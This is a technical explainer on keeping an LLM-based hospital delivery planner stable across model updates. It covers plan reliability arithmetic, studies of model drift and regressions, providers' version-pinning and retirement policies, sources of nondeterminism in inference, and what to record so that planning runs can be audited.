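If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 20-step plan succeeds 82% of the time. If per-step success drops to 97%, the plan succeeds only 54% of the time. The drop is hard to see in single steps, because there are three errors in every hundred instead of one. Plan success also falls, from 82% to 74%, if the new model writes 30 steps where the old one wrote 20 and each step is still 99% reliable.

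Checking each step and retrying it once if it fails recovers most of the loss. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, so its reliability rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)².

| Reliability per step | 20 steps, no retry | Reliability per step with a check and one retry | 20 steps with a check and one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| 97% | 54% | 99.91% | 98% |

This result assumes a checker that catches every error and a retry that is independent of the first attempt, and neither is realistic. If the checker catches only four errors in five, the 97% case recovers to 87% instead of 98%. About nine in ten of the remaining failures are then errors the checker missed, the kind that send a robot to the wrong ward.

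Retries are also far from independent, because a model that misreads a request once will often misread it again. Chen and colleagues asked two versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. The first version changed its answer 2.8% of the time and the second 7.0%. These figures are only a rough guide, because answering opinion questions differs from planning and the researchers had turned the randomness down. If a retry corrected a wrong step 7% of the time, the 97% case would rise only from 54% to 57%. Sending the model the validator's error message should help more than repeating the request, because it gives the model new information.

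The hospital can check and retry a written plan as often as it likes before a robot moves, but a retry cannot undo a step that a robot has already taken, such as R2 handing the insulin to the wrong nurse.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. Some wrong steps do little harm, such as a detour through a longer corridor. Errors also tend to cluster, since one misread map can spoil five steps together. At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more plans without errors. In the planning tests described earlier, Corrêa and colleagues found several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for a lift that carries passengers between floors. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being right, a plan of that length would succeed about once in 35 million attempts. The model must have been far more reliable than that on such a repetitive task, so the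 hospital should measure the success of whole plans rather than calculate it from single steps.

Research on judging search results offers some evidence that multi-step tasks magnify small changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared two prompts across successive versions of several model families. The prompt that required a rigid series of steps produced many more regressions than the other in nearly all the families. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that a small shift in the weights can change one step and with it the final judgement. But when a new version was much worse overall, the rigid steps reduced the decline.

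### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In the best-known measurements of such changes, Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight kinds of task. They used the same prompts for both dates, set the temperature to 0.1 and added no system prompt.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
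| Writing code that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removal of any surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Answering opinion questions at all | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Question-answering agent, exact answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The agent is the closest of these to a planner. It came from LangChain, a popular software library, and followed the ReAct pattern of choosing one action at a time. It searched Wikipedia passages to answer questions that required several pieces of information. LangChain's prompt required the model to write each reply as an action followed by text, which was the only format the software could parse.

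Chen and colleagues suggest that format errors were one reason GPT-4 scored 1.2% in March, but they do not count how many failures these errors caused. In their example, the question was whether two politicians were Democrats or Republicans. The March version found the answer, that both were Democrats, but wrote it in the wrong format, so LangChain could not parse it.

The June version scored 37.8% with the same prompt and software, so the update repaired the pipeline. GPT-3.5's score fell by almost nine points. For both models, more than 80% of the final answers differed between the two dates. A planner's success can therefore depend as much on how well the model's output fits the parser as on the model's knowledge.

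The code results show the opposite effect on GPT-4. In June it wrapped its programs in display formatting marks, although the prompt asked for code only, and the marks stopped the programs from running. Without the marks, the June programs were better than the March ones. Once a customer had found the problem, they could have fixed it with a line of code that stripped the marks.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the study. They distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour. Capability comes mostly from long, expensive initial training, while fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, can change behaviour. A model may stop doing something in response to a particular prompt but still be able to do it. In their view, the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability.

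Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the study's first version, in which, VentureBeat reported, accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. All 500 numbers in that test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers (numbers with smaller factors), the March version still almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". Each version was giving mostly the same answer regardless of the number, so a test containing only primes gave the March version a high score and the June version a low one. They also noted that the researchers had not checked whether the code was correct once the extra text was removed.

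The final version of the study addressed both points by testing 500 primes and 500 composites, which gave the figures of 84.0% and 51.1%, and by adding results for code without the surrounding text. The June version of the model still classified almost 99% of the numbers as composite, much as the critics had found. The March version's 84% looks inconsistent with the critics' claim that it was guessing too, but the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were divisible by 2 or 5 and easy to recognise.

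Part of the decline came from a change in how the June version responded to instructions. In March, the prompt's instruction to reason step by step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The instruction no longer helped in June because the model did not follow it and answered in about four characters on average, down from 638.

The distinction between capability and behaviour matters to researchers who want to know whether models are getting worse. James Zou, one of the study's authors, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether they are. The distinction matters much less to a hospital whose parser has stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point, and write that code built on an API might break if the model's behaviour changes.

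The study compared two snapshots with different dates, so it shows what a customer could encounter when moving from one to the other, deliberately or through an alias. It does not show that a pinned version changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

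### Newer models plan much better

Language models have become much better at planning since 2023. Corrêa and colleagues tested models on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, such as stacking blocks, running a lift and delivering packages by truck, with 45 tasks in each. Each model received the formal PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and had one attempt per task.

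The researchers compared the models with LAMA, a classical planner often used as a standard, which had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. They also ran the test with every name replaced by a random string, so the models could not use words like "truck" or "drive" as clues to what an object or action does. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the formal rules.

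| Planner | Tasks solved out of 360, ordinary names | Tasks solved out of 360, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Performance rose sharply across OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random names, and GPT-5 matched LAMA on the tasks with ordinary names. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely cause of the improvement.

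With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, while the drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than 6%. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so earlier exposure to similar problems may have helped it there. However, it also did almost as well as before in the other four, solving only seven fewer tasks in total. If the hospital's database calls the pharmacy `LOC-0417`, a model that relies heavily on meaningful names may plan worse than its published scores suggest, and an update could change how much the labels matter.

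A hospital that had stayed with GPT-4.1 to keep its plans stable would have missed most of these gains, so refusing all updates would be a poor policy.

### Why a better model can break a working pipeline

A higher average can hide regressions, which *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls "negative flips". The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's successes that the new version gets wrong. Suppose the old model plans 800 of the hospital's 1,000 test deliveries correctly and the new one plans 850. If the negative flip rate is 5%, the new model fails on 40 deliveries that the old one planned correctly and succeeds on 90 that the old one got wrong. The average rises from 80% to 85%, but staff had learned to trust the planner with the 40 deliveries it now gets wrong.

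Sheng and Lu measured such losses in five updates of small models with public weights. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one newer version answered "howler monkey", while its predecessor had correctly answered "blue whale". On one set of programming problems, every new version failed at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so random variation does not explain the losses. The leading hosted models are much larger, and their rates may differ. Predicting which tasks will regress is a separate problem.

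In the GPT-4 study, the hosted model's accuracy on the medical questions fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between about 4% and 8% of all answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and up to about 4% from wrong to right.

Planning scores can hide losses in the same way. With random names, Gemini's total rose from 203 to 231 between versions 3 and 3.1, but its score on stacking blocks fell from 39 to 31 out of 45. With one attempt per task and many domains to compare, chance could account for some of that fall. An unchanged score can also hide regressions. Both versions solved 30 of the 45 truck-delivery tasks with ordinary names, but the new version could have failed up to 15 tasks that the old one solved and made up for them by solving others. GPT-5 and LAMA also had almost the same total, but GPT-5 solved 45 tasks in a domain where a worker collects spanners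 to tighten nuts, and LAMA solved 15. On the planetary rover tasks, GPT-5 solved 14 and LAMA 34.

One reason for such unevenness may be that planning requires more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions to models from three families. Two abilities best explained the results: judging whether an action is possible now and what it will change, and judging whether a goal is reachable and what must happen on the way to it. The first ability improved with larger models and longer reasoning, but the second improved little.

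In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances for each ability, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with chances of 95% and 50% succeeds 47.5% of the time, and raising the first to 99% increases this only to 49.5%. A better model might become very good at checking whether R2 can load the cold box and still fail to detect that no robot can reach ward 4 while the lift is broken. Huang and colleagues tested models of at most 27 billion parameters (learned numbers), so the pattern may be weaker in the largest hosted models.

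Over months of use, the hospital's engineers adjust the pipeline's prompts, limits and checks until the old model works well, and some of these adjustments make its successor perform worse. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work. The new model may also not support the old settings. Engineers who want consistent plans often choose a low temperature, but Corrêa and colleagues could run GPT-5 only at a temperature of 1.0, while they ran the other models at 0.1. OpenAI tells customers to remove the temperature setting when they use GPT-6 models with reasoning.

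The validator may also fit the old model too closely. Engineers usually add a rule after they have seen a plan break it, so the rules cover mistakes the old model made. If a new model makes half as many mistakes, but different ones, more bad plans could pass the checks. Suppose the old model produced 20 bad plans a month and the validator caught 19, so one reached the robots. If the new model produces ten and the validator catches seven, three will reach the robots.

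Reverting to the old model can also be risky once the engineers have adapted the pipeline to the new one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that after a successful upgrade, reverting to the older version could cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade had. A hospital that keeps the old model in reserve should also keep the prompts, settings and validator rules that worked with it.

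## Pinning a model version, and what a pin leaves free

Pinning the model lets the hospital choose when its planner moves to a new version, until the provider withdraws the old one. How much this protects the hospital depends on what the provider has promised about the pinned name.

### What the providers promise

The terms below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent documentation from OpenAI, Google, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Microsoft resells models from OpenAI and other companies through its Foundry service.

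| Service | Names that stay fixed | Names that move | Minimum notice of retirement | Requests after retirement | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Every model ID, with or without a date | Short aliases of models before 4.6, such as `claude-opus-4-5` | 60 days | Fail | 30 November 2026 or later |
| OpenAI API | Dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | Aliases such as `gpt-5.6` and `chat-latest` | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail | November 2026 |
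| Google's Gemini API | No firm promise; stable models "usually don't change" | `gemini-flash-latest` and similar names | 2 weeks for previews; none stated for stable models | Fail or go to another model | July 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Stable versions, such as `gemini-2.0-flash-001` | Auto-updated aliases, such as `gemini-2.0-flash` | None stated, but new access ends a month before | Typically fail | May 2026 |
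| Microsoft Foundry | Versions of generally available models | Previews, and deployments set to upgrade automatically | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Fail or go to another model, depending on the customer's setting | April and May 2026 |

Google's promise for the Gemini API is the weakest. Google released `gemini-3.5-flash` as a stable model on 19 May 2026 and redirected the name to `gemini-3.6-flash` on 8 October, 142 days later. Its changelog has no earlier warning of that redirect. In September, Google told existing users of its 2.5 models that those models were not deprecated. It deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November and began redirecting both names on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's notices. Requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` now go to a model from the cheaper Flash series, and that model does not accept some of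 the old settings.

Google designed the `latest` aliases to switch to new models. It used to promise two weeks' notice by email before each switch, but Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that since 20 July 2026 the promise has covered only breaking changes. A new model that puts linen ahead of insulin would not break the API, so the hospital might get no warning. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a developer who had noticed less consistent results asked Google for a name that always refers to the same unchanged model, which Google's naming rules for the Gemini API do not guarantee.

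Google Cloud, which sells many of the same models to businesses, looks like a safer place to pin them. On 16 November, its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed `gemini-3.5-flash` and `gemini-3.7-flash` as supported, more than five weeks after the Gemini API had started redirecting both names. The listing does not prove that Google Cloud still serves the original weights under those names, but it is better evidence than the Gemini API provides.

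On Microsoft's service, a customer creates a deployment, which links a model version to an upgrade setting. Microsoft offers three settings:

- `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` moves the deployment whenever Microsoft adopts a new default version, with at least two weeks' notice.
- `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` keeps the version until it retires and then upgrades the deployment.
- `NoAutoUpgrade` never upgrades the deployment, which stops working when the version retires.

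A hospital that wants to pin a model version against automatic upgrades needs the `NoAutoUpgrade` setting. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two 2024 versions of GPT-4o and upgraded standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1. Standard deployments of GPT-5.1 had not been available in any region before then, so customers could not have tested the replacement on the same type of deployment. Microsoft does not automatically upgrade provisioned deployments, for which customers reserve capacity.

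One of those GPT-4o versions, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, remains available from OpenAI until 14 January 2027, more than nine months after Microsoft retired it. Retirement dates can also differ between two services of the same company. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reported that the Gemini API listed no shutdown date for that model while Google Cloud listed 20 October 2026. A provider can also postpone a retirement, as Google Cloud did for one image model by more than five months. The hospital therefore needs to follow the schedule of the service it calls.

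### Why a name without a date can be fixed

Anthropic's older alias `claude-sonnet-4-5` would have moved if the company had released another snapshot of version 4.5.

Since the 4.6 generation, each Claude release has had a single ID with no date. The version number alone now identifies the release, because Anthropic gives any updated model a new ID. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that `claude-sonnet-4-6` always points to the newest version.

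An audit script that accepts only names with dates would therefore reject `claude-opus-5-5`, which is fixed, and accept `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, which Google redirected twice in 2025. OpenAI's `gpt-5.6` looks much like an Anthropic ID but is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`. On Google Cloud, `gemini-2.5-pro` names both a stable version and an auto-updated alias. The hospital should keep a list of approved names, with the provider's written promise next to each.

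### What can change under a fixed name

Anthropic's promise covers a model's weights and configuration, but not the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic. Updates to those three occasionally change behaviour slightly.

Each of these parts can affect a plan. The router sends the request to a server, and servers can differ, as Anthropic's faults in 2025 showed. A safety classifier screens requests or answers for dangerous content. If Anthropic makes one stricter, the model may decline a request it accepted the day before, such as one to move bacterial samples. The sampling logic turns the model's probabilities into text, so a change there can alter which ward appears in step 8.

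Other providers also change the serving stack under existing model names. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the model and its weights were unchanged, but this does not guarantee identical answers. In March, it repaired GPT-5.4's image encoder, which converts pictures into a form the model can use. It told customers that some uses might improve and that they did not need to do anything. The repair could still have changed the hospital's plans if they relied on photographs of stock.

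Microsoft makes the stronger claim that weights and APIs are fixed for generally available models and that security patches to the software running them do not affect outputs. Customers cannot directly verify this, and Anthropic's compiler fault showed that numerical code can have unintended effects, so it is probably safest to read the claim as a promise not to change outputs intentionally.

### How to pin a planner

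The first job is to find every place where the pipeline names a model. The main planning call is usually easy to find, but there may also be calls that repair a rejected plan, summarise a long history or use a fallback model after a refusal, as well as any cheaper model inside a rented harness. Model names can also be in configuration files, environment variables and library defaults. A search of the code can miss some of these, so the hospital should compare its list with the provider's usage records. Anthropic lets customers export usage broken down by API key and model, and a model that appears there but not on the hospital's list reveals a call the engineers overlooked.

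The engineers then replace each alias with a fixed ID and write down everything else that shapes the response. For the delivery planner, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "route": "Anthropic API, called directly",
  "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "model_in_response": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "api_version": "2026-10-21",
  "reasoning_effort": "high",
  "max_output_tokens": 16000,
  "retry_on_other_model": false,
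  "system_prompt": "planner-prompt v14",
  "tool_definitions": "robot-tools v9",
  "harness": "hospital-harness 3.2.1",
  "earliest_retirement": "2027-09-22"
}
```

The record sets reasoning effort explicitly because defaults differ between models, and providers can change them. OpenAI, for example, announced a default of medium effort when it released GPT-5.5.

The record contains no sampling settings because the hospital can no longer choose them. These settings are usually temperature, `top_p` and `top_k`; the last two limit which tokens the model may pick. Anthropic removed all three in the API version of 21 October 2026, and a request that includes one now returns an error. Google deprecated the same settings in July. If a model still accepts these settings, the hospital should set them. For other models, the provider controls the sampling, and pinning the version cannot keep it constant.

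Prompts and tool definitions belong in the hospital's own version control, so that every edit leaves a record. Some providers offer to store prompts on their servers, but the hospital would then depend on that service too. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its reusable prompt objects for 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own code. The hospital should also install one exact version of the harness and turn off automatic updates. If the provider runs the harness, the hospital may not be able to pin its version.

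If the hospital uses a reseller, it should pin one serving company as well as the model name and turn off automatic switching between companies, since two companies can run the same weights on different hardware and software. Model names also vary by platform. For example, `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on Anthropic's API is `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, the IDs of some newer Claude models need a prefix such as `us.` or `global.`, which the hospital should also record because it determines the regions where Amazon may process the request.

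Finally, the program should check the model name in every response against the expected name before it reads the plan. If the names differ or the response doesn't include one, the program should reject the plan and alert staff. A planner that chooses one action at a time needs this check on each call, because a redirect can begin halfway through a job. Engineers should take the expected name from a response they have already tested, since a reseller may use different names for the same model in requests and responses.

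This check would have caught Google's redirect in May 2025, but not DeepSeek's swaps under unchanged names or Anthropic's faults in the serving stack. The provider fills in the field, so a matching name shows only which model the provider says it used.

### How long a pin lasts

A pin ends when the provider retires the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 snapshot is dated 7 August 2025 and shuts down on 11 December 2026, 491 days (just over 16 months) later. OpenAI announced the retirement on 11 June 2026, giving customers 183 days to move.

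| Model name | Released | Shut down or redirected | Life | Notice given | Stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| `o3-2025-04-16` | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months | 6 months |
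| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days | 60 days |
| `gemini-4-argon` | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days | None for stable models |

A snapshot's lifetime runs from its release, so a hospital that adopted GPT-5 six months after launch could use it for only about ten months.

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons and for specialised variants, but OpenAI does not say that either exception applies here. Six months' notice is therefore likely but not guaranteed, so it makes sense for customers to have a plan for a shorter period.

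Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period, though recently by a small margin. It gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3 in June 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for the five retirements it announced with dates in 2026. It also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model, usually about a year after release, although it calls these dates tentative. For Opus 5.5, the date is 22 September 2027. Models can remain active beyond these dates, as Haiku 4.5 did after 15 October 2026.

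Preview models are a poor choice for a pin. On 7 May 2026, Google announced that it would withdraw `gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview` from the Gemini API 18 days later. A Google Cloud customer was basing a production system's decisions strictly on the same preview. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the customer described even minor changes in output as a serious risk and asked how long the model would remain available.

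Providers send notices by email, often to the account holder, who may not know that a robot planner depends on the model. A daily automatic check of retirement dates is more reliable. OpenAI's list of models includes an optional `shutdown_date` field, and Microsoft provides retirement dates in a similar way. For Microsoft models, the check should read the date rather than the status label. Microsoft's documentation uses "deprecated" for a model that still works for existing customers, but in its API the value `Deprecated` means that the model has already retired, so a script that waits for that value would raise the alarm only after planning had stopped.

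### When pinning is worth the cost

The main benefit of a pin is that test results stay relevant. If the hospital approves a planner in March and pins the model version, its engineers can reasonably expect similar plans in June, and they have fewer possible causes to investigate if the plans change. The hospital can also schedule an upgrade for a week when enough staff can watch the robots.

A customer who pins a model version misses improvements that require new weights, including better planning and better resistance to instructions hidden in a delivery note. The customer still receives fixes to the serving stack, such as the repair of GPT-5.4's image encoder. These updates make a pin less of a security risk than it might seem, but also less stable.

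Waiting also makes the eventual move larger. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, so a customer who stayed with GPT-4.1 until the end skips the GPT-5 series. Prompts, settings and validator rules may all need changes at once, which makes it harder to find the cause of a failed plan. Moving to every new release also has drawbacks, because each move needs tests and can bring regressions.

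The notice period may be too short for these tests. Suppose the hospital needs 90 days to approve a new planner. Anthropic's minimum notice is 60 days, so an engineer who waits for the notice could finish a month late. For Opus 5.5, it is safest to begin by 24 June 2027, 90 days before the earliest expected retirement, even if Anthropic hasn't announced a date. Microsoft sets retirement dates at launch, normally 18 months ahead, but chooses the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before the old model retires. Customers with provisioned deployments may get only 30 days to test that replacement in their own region.

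Pinning is worth these drawbacks for a planner that controls robots, provided the hospital also plans its upgrades. Upgrading once a year would replace most of the OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots above before they are retired, with time to postpone if the tests go badly. An alias is less risky for a planner that only drafts suggestions for a person to review.

### Running the weights yourself

The strongest pin is a copy of a model's published weights on the hospital's own computers. Nobody else can redirect or retire that copy. The engineers can record a hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents, and check it each time the planner starts. If the file has changed, the hash will almost certainly differ.

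Besides the weights, the hospital has to freeze the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, and the template that combines the system prompt and the user's request into one text. It also has to freeze the program that runs the model, the graphics drivers and the number format. The number format matters because operators often store weights in fewer bits to save memory, which changes the model's calculations even though the model keeps the same name.

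Some variation remains even when the model version is pinned. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the last digits. In common 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on the type of chip and on how many requests the server processes together. A small rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later step may then differ. Random sampling adds variation unless the engineers turn it off. The planner's inputs also change as the hospital opens wards, buys robots and stocks new medicines.

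Self-hosting is expensive. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 GB of memory for its weights alone at two bytes each, which is more than two 80 GB graphics processors can hold. The hospital would need spare hardware for breakdowns and staff who could repair the service at any hour. It would also have to install security fixes and provide its own safety filters. It could not use models whose weights are unavailable, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

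Renting open weights from a hosting company costs less than running them in-house but gives a weaker pin. For example, Google Cloud offers DeepSeek's October model under the dated name DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, while DeepSeek's own API served it under the undated name `deepseek-flash`. The dated name identifies the version, but the host still controls the serving stack, and outside researchers have found changes in the behaviour of hosted open-weight models. If the host withdraws the model, the customer can move the same weights to another host or run them itself, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

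## Recording planning runs so that they can be repeated and audited

The hospital may have to account for a delivery after the provider has changed or retired the model that planned it. Suppose ward 4 orders insulin early on 3 December 2026 and R2 takes it to ward 7. The engineers may want to reproduce the plan, measure how often the planner succeeds at such tasks, or explain what went wrong, and each aim needs different evidence.

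| Aim | While the provider serves the same snapshot | After the provider changes or withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Get the same plan again | Reliable from a saved copy, unreliable from the model | Possible only from a saved copy |
| Get the same success rate again | Possible, within the range of chance, by repeating many runs | Impossible with new runs, though engineers can score saved plans again |
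| Explain the plan afterwards | Possible from the record, and engineers can test an explanation by changing the prompt | Possible from the record, but without further tests on the model |

Saved plans are useful because they can be scored again. If the hospital adds a rule to its validator in May, it can run the new version on every plan saved since January and count how many would have failed. But it cannot find out how a retired model would have handled a ward that opened in April. The engineers cannot collect new runs after the retirement date, so they should run their test tasks several times before then and save every reply. A hospital that runs published weights itself can go back to the old model at any time.

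The record of a planning run explains the pipeline's behavior better than the model's. It can show that the request named ward 4 and the reply named ward 7, but not why the model wrote 7. Some models return written reasoning, which is worth saving, but this is also model output and may not describe what produced the plan.

### Why identical requests get different answers

An LLM's answers to the same prompt can vary even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the variation caused by sampling because the software then always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines article by Horace He, reports a test of this on an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. The prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" was sent 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The requests produced 80 different answers, and the most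 common one appeared only 78 times, so someone trying to reproduce a saved answer would have had at most a 7.8% chance of getting it on the next request.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each answer then built on its own earlier text, so the answers could diverge further. A 20-step plan in JSON is roughly as long as these answers. It would probably vary less because its strict format leaves the model fewer choices, but a single split between `ward_4` and `ward_7` would be enough to send the insulin to the wrong ward.

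The differences start with rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines found that in language models they are not explained by the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's parallel cores finish, though many people blame it. The calculation that produces a model's next token does not normally use operations whose result depends on that order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave exactly the same result each time.

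The article instead traces most of the variation to other customers' requests:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is.
2. The kernels, small programs that carry out each calculation on the processor, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, one core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split a request's sum among several cores and then combine the parts.
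3. The different order of addition changes the last digits of the result, which can decide between two almost equally likely tokens.

The hospital's request may share a server with few others at 3 a.m. and many at noon, so the same text could produce different plans. The server would repeat its answer exactly if every request in the batch were the same as before, but a customer controls only its own request. A different type of chip or a new version of the numerical software can also change the rounding.

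Thinking Machines solves this with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations need them: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention is the hardest, because ordinary kernels split the earlier tokens into however many pieces keep all the cores busy, and that number can change with the batch size. The new kernel fixes the piece size instead. For example, it always divides 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the order of addition stays the same.

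With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the default software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions, neither of which was fully optimised.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, built on the batch-invariant kernels. It identifies another source of variation in SGLang, a cache that reuses earlier computation for prompts with the same beginning. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels require new code and add a fixed overhead even when few requests need repeatable answers. They propose a method called verified speculation instead.

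These tools are useful to a hospital that runs its own model, but customers of a hosted model cannot install kernels on the provider's servers. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) note in *Belief-State Engine* that commercial APIs do not guarantee identical outputs even at temperature zero. The hospital's pinned model does not accept a temperature setting, so its plans also vary through ordinary sampling. The hospital can therefore reliably recover an old plan only if it saved that plan.

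### What to record for each run

The record of the pinned configuration describes how the planner should run. A run record describes what happened on one occasion. For the lost insulin, it might look like this, with only two of the 20 tool results shown:

```json
{
  "run": "2026-12-03-0300",
  "call": 1,
  "sent": "2026-12-03T03:00:02Z",
  "received": "2026-12-03T03:00:41Z",
  "request_id": "req_8c41",
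  "model_requested": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "model_returned": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "backend_id": null,
  "settings": {"api_version": "2026-10-21",
               "reasoning_effort": "high",
               "max_output_tokens": 16000},
  "harness": "hospital-harness 3.2.1",
  "prompt": "prompts/2026-12-03-0300.txt",
  "tool_definitions": "tools/v9.json",
  "reply": "replies/2026-12-03-0300.json",
  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
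  "validator": {"version": "5.4", "verdict": "pass", "errors": []},
  "tool_results": [
    {"step": 8, "result": "R2 arrived at ward_7",
     "at": "2026-12-03T03:11:20Z"},
    {"step": 9, "result": "nurse_on_duty accepted insulin",
     "at": "2026-12-03T03:12:05Z"}
  ]
}
```

The files named in the record contain the full text, because a label such as "planner-prompt v14" would omit the stock levels, open requests and robot positions included in each half-hour's prompt. The hospital needs one record for every call, including failed attempts and retries, because otherwise a plan that passed on the third try would look as reliable as one that passed on the first.

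| Field | What it can help an auditor rule out |
|---|---|
| Times | A plan that arrived after the stock or the robots had moved; a link with an incident the provider announced for another date |
| Model requested and returned | A wrong name in the hospital's code, or a redirect that the provider discloses |
| Backend identifier | A change in the server configuration, if the provider supplies an identifier and updates it reliably |
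| Settings and harness version | A changed limit, a new default or an update to the hospital's own software |
| Full prompt | A wrong order from the ward, or missing or outdated stock figures |
| Tool definitions | A renamed tool or a new description that misled the model |
| Full reply and stop reason | A refusal, a reply cut off by the length limit, or a parser that altered the plan |
| Validator version and verdict | A plan that skipped the check, or an older set of rules |
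| Tool results | A robot that went to the wrong place despite correct instructions |

An auditor can compare these fields in order. If the saved prompt names ward 4 and the saved reply names ward 7, the ward's order and the parser were both correct. The tool results show that R2 did as instructed. The mistake therefore arose after the provider received the request and before it replied. The validator missed it because no rule compared destinations with orders.

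The hospital cannot narrow down the cause much further. No customer can record which weights produced the reply, the chip type, the batch size, or the versions of the provider's router, safety classifiers and sampling code. The model may have given ward 7 a higher probability, or a fault like Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug may have dropped the correct token. If the API returns logprobs, they are worth saving, because a high probability for `ward_4` would point to a sampling fault. Otherwise, the hospital can only send the provider the request ID and time and ask what happened.

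The backend identifier in the example is `null` because the API returned none. An explicit `null` is better than a missing field, which could also mean that the program failed to save the value.

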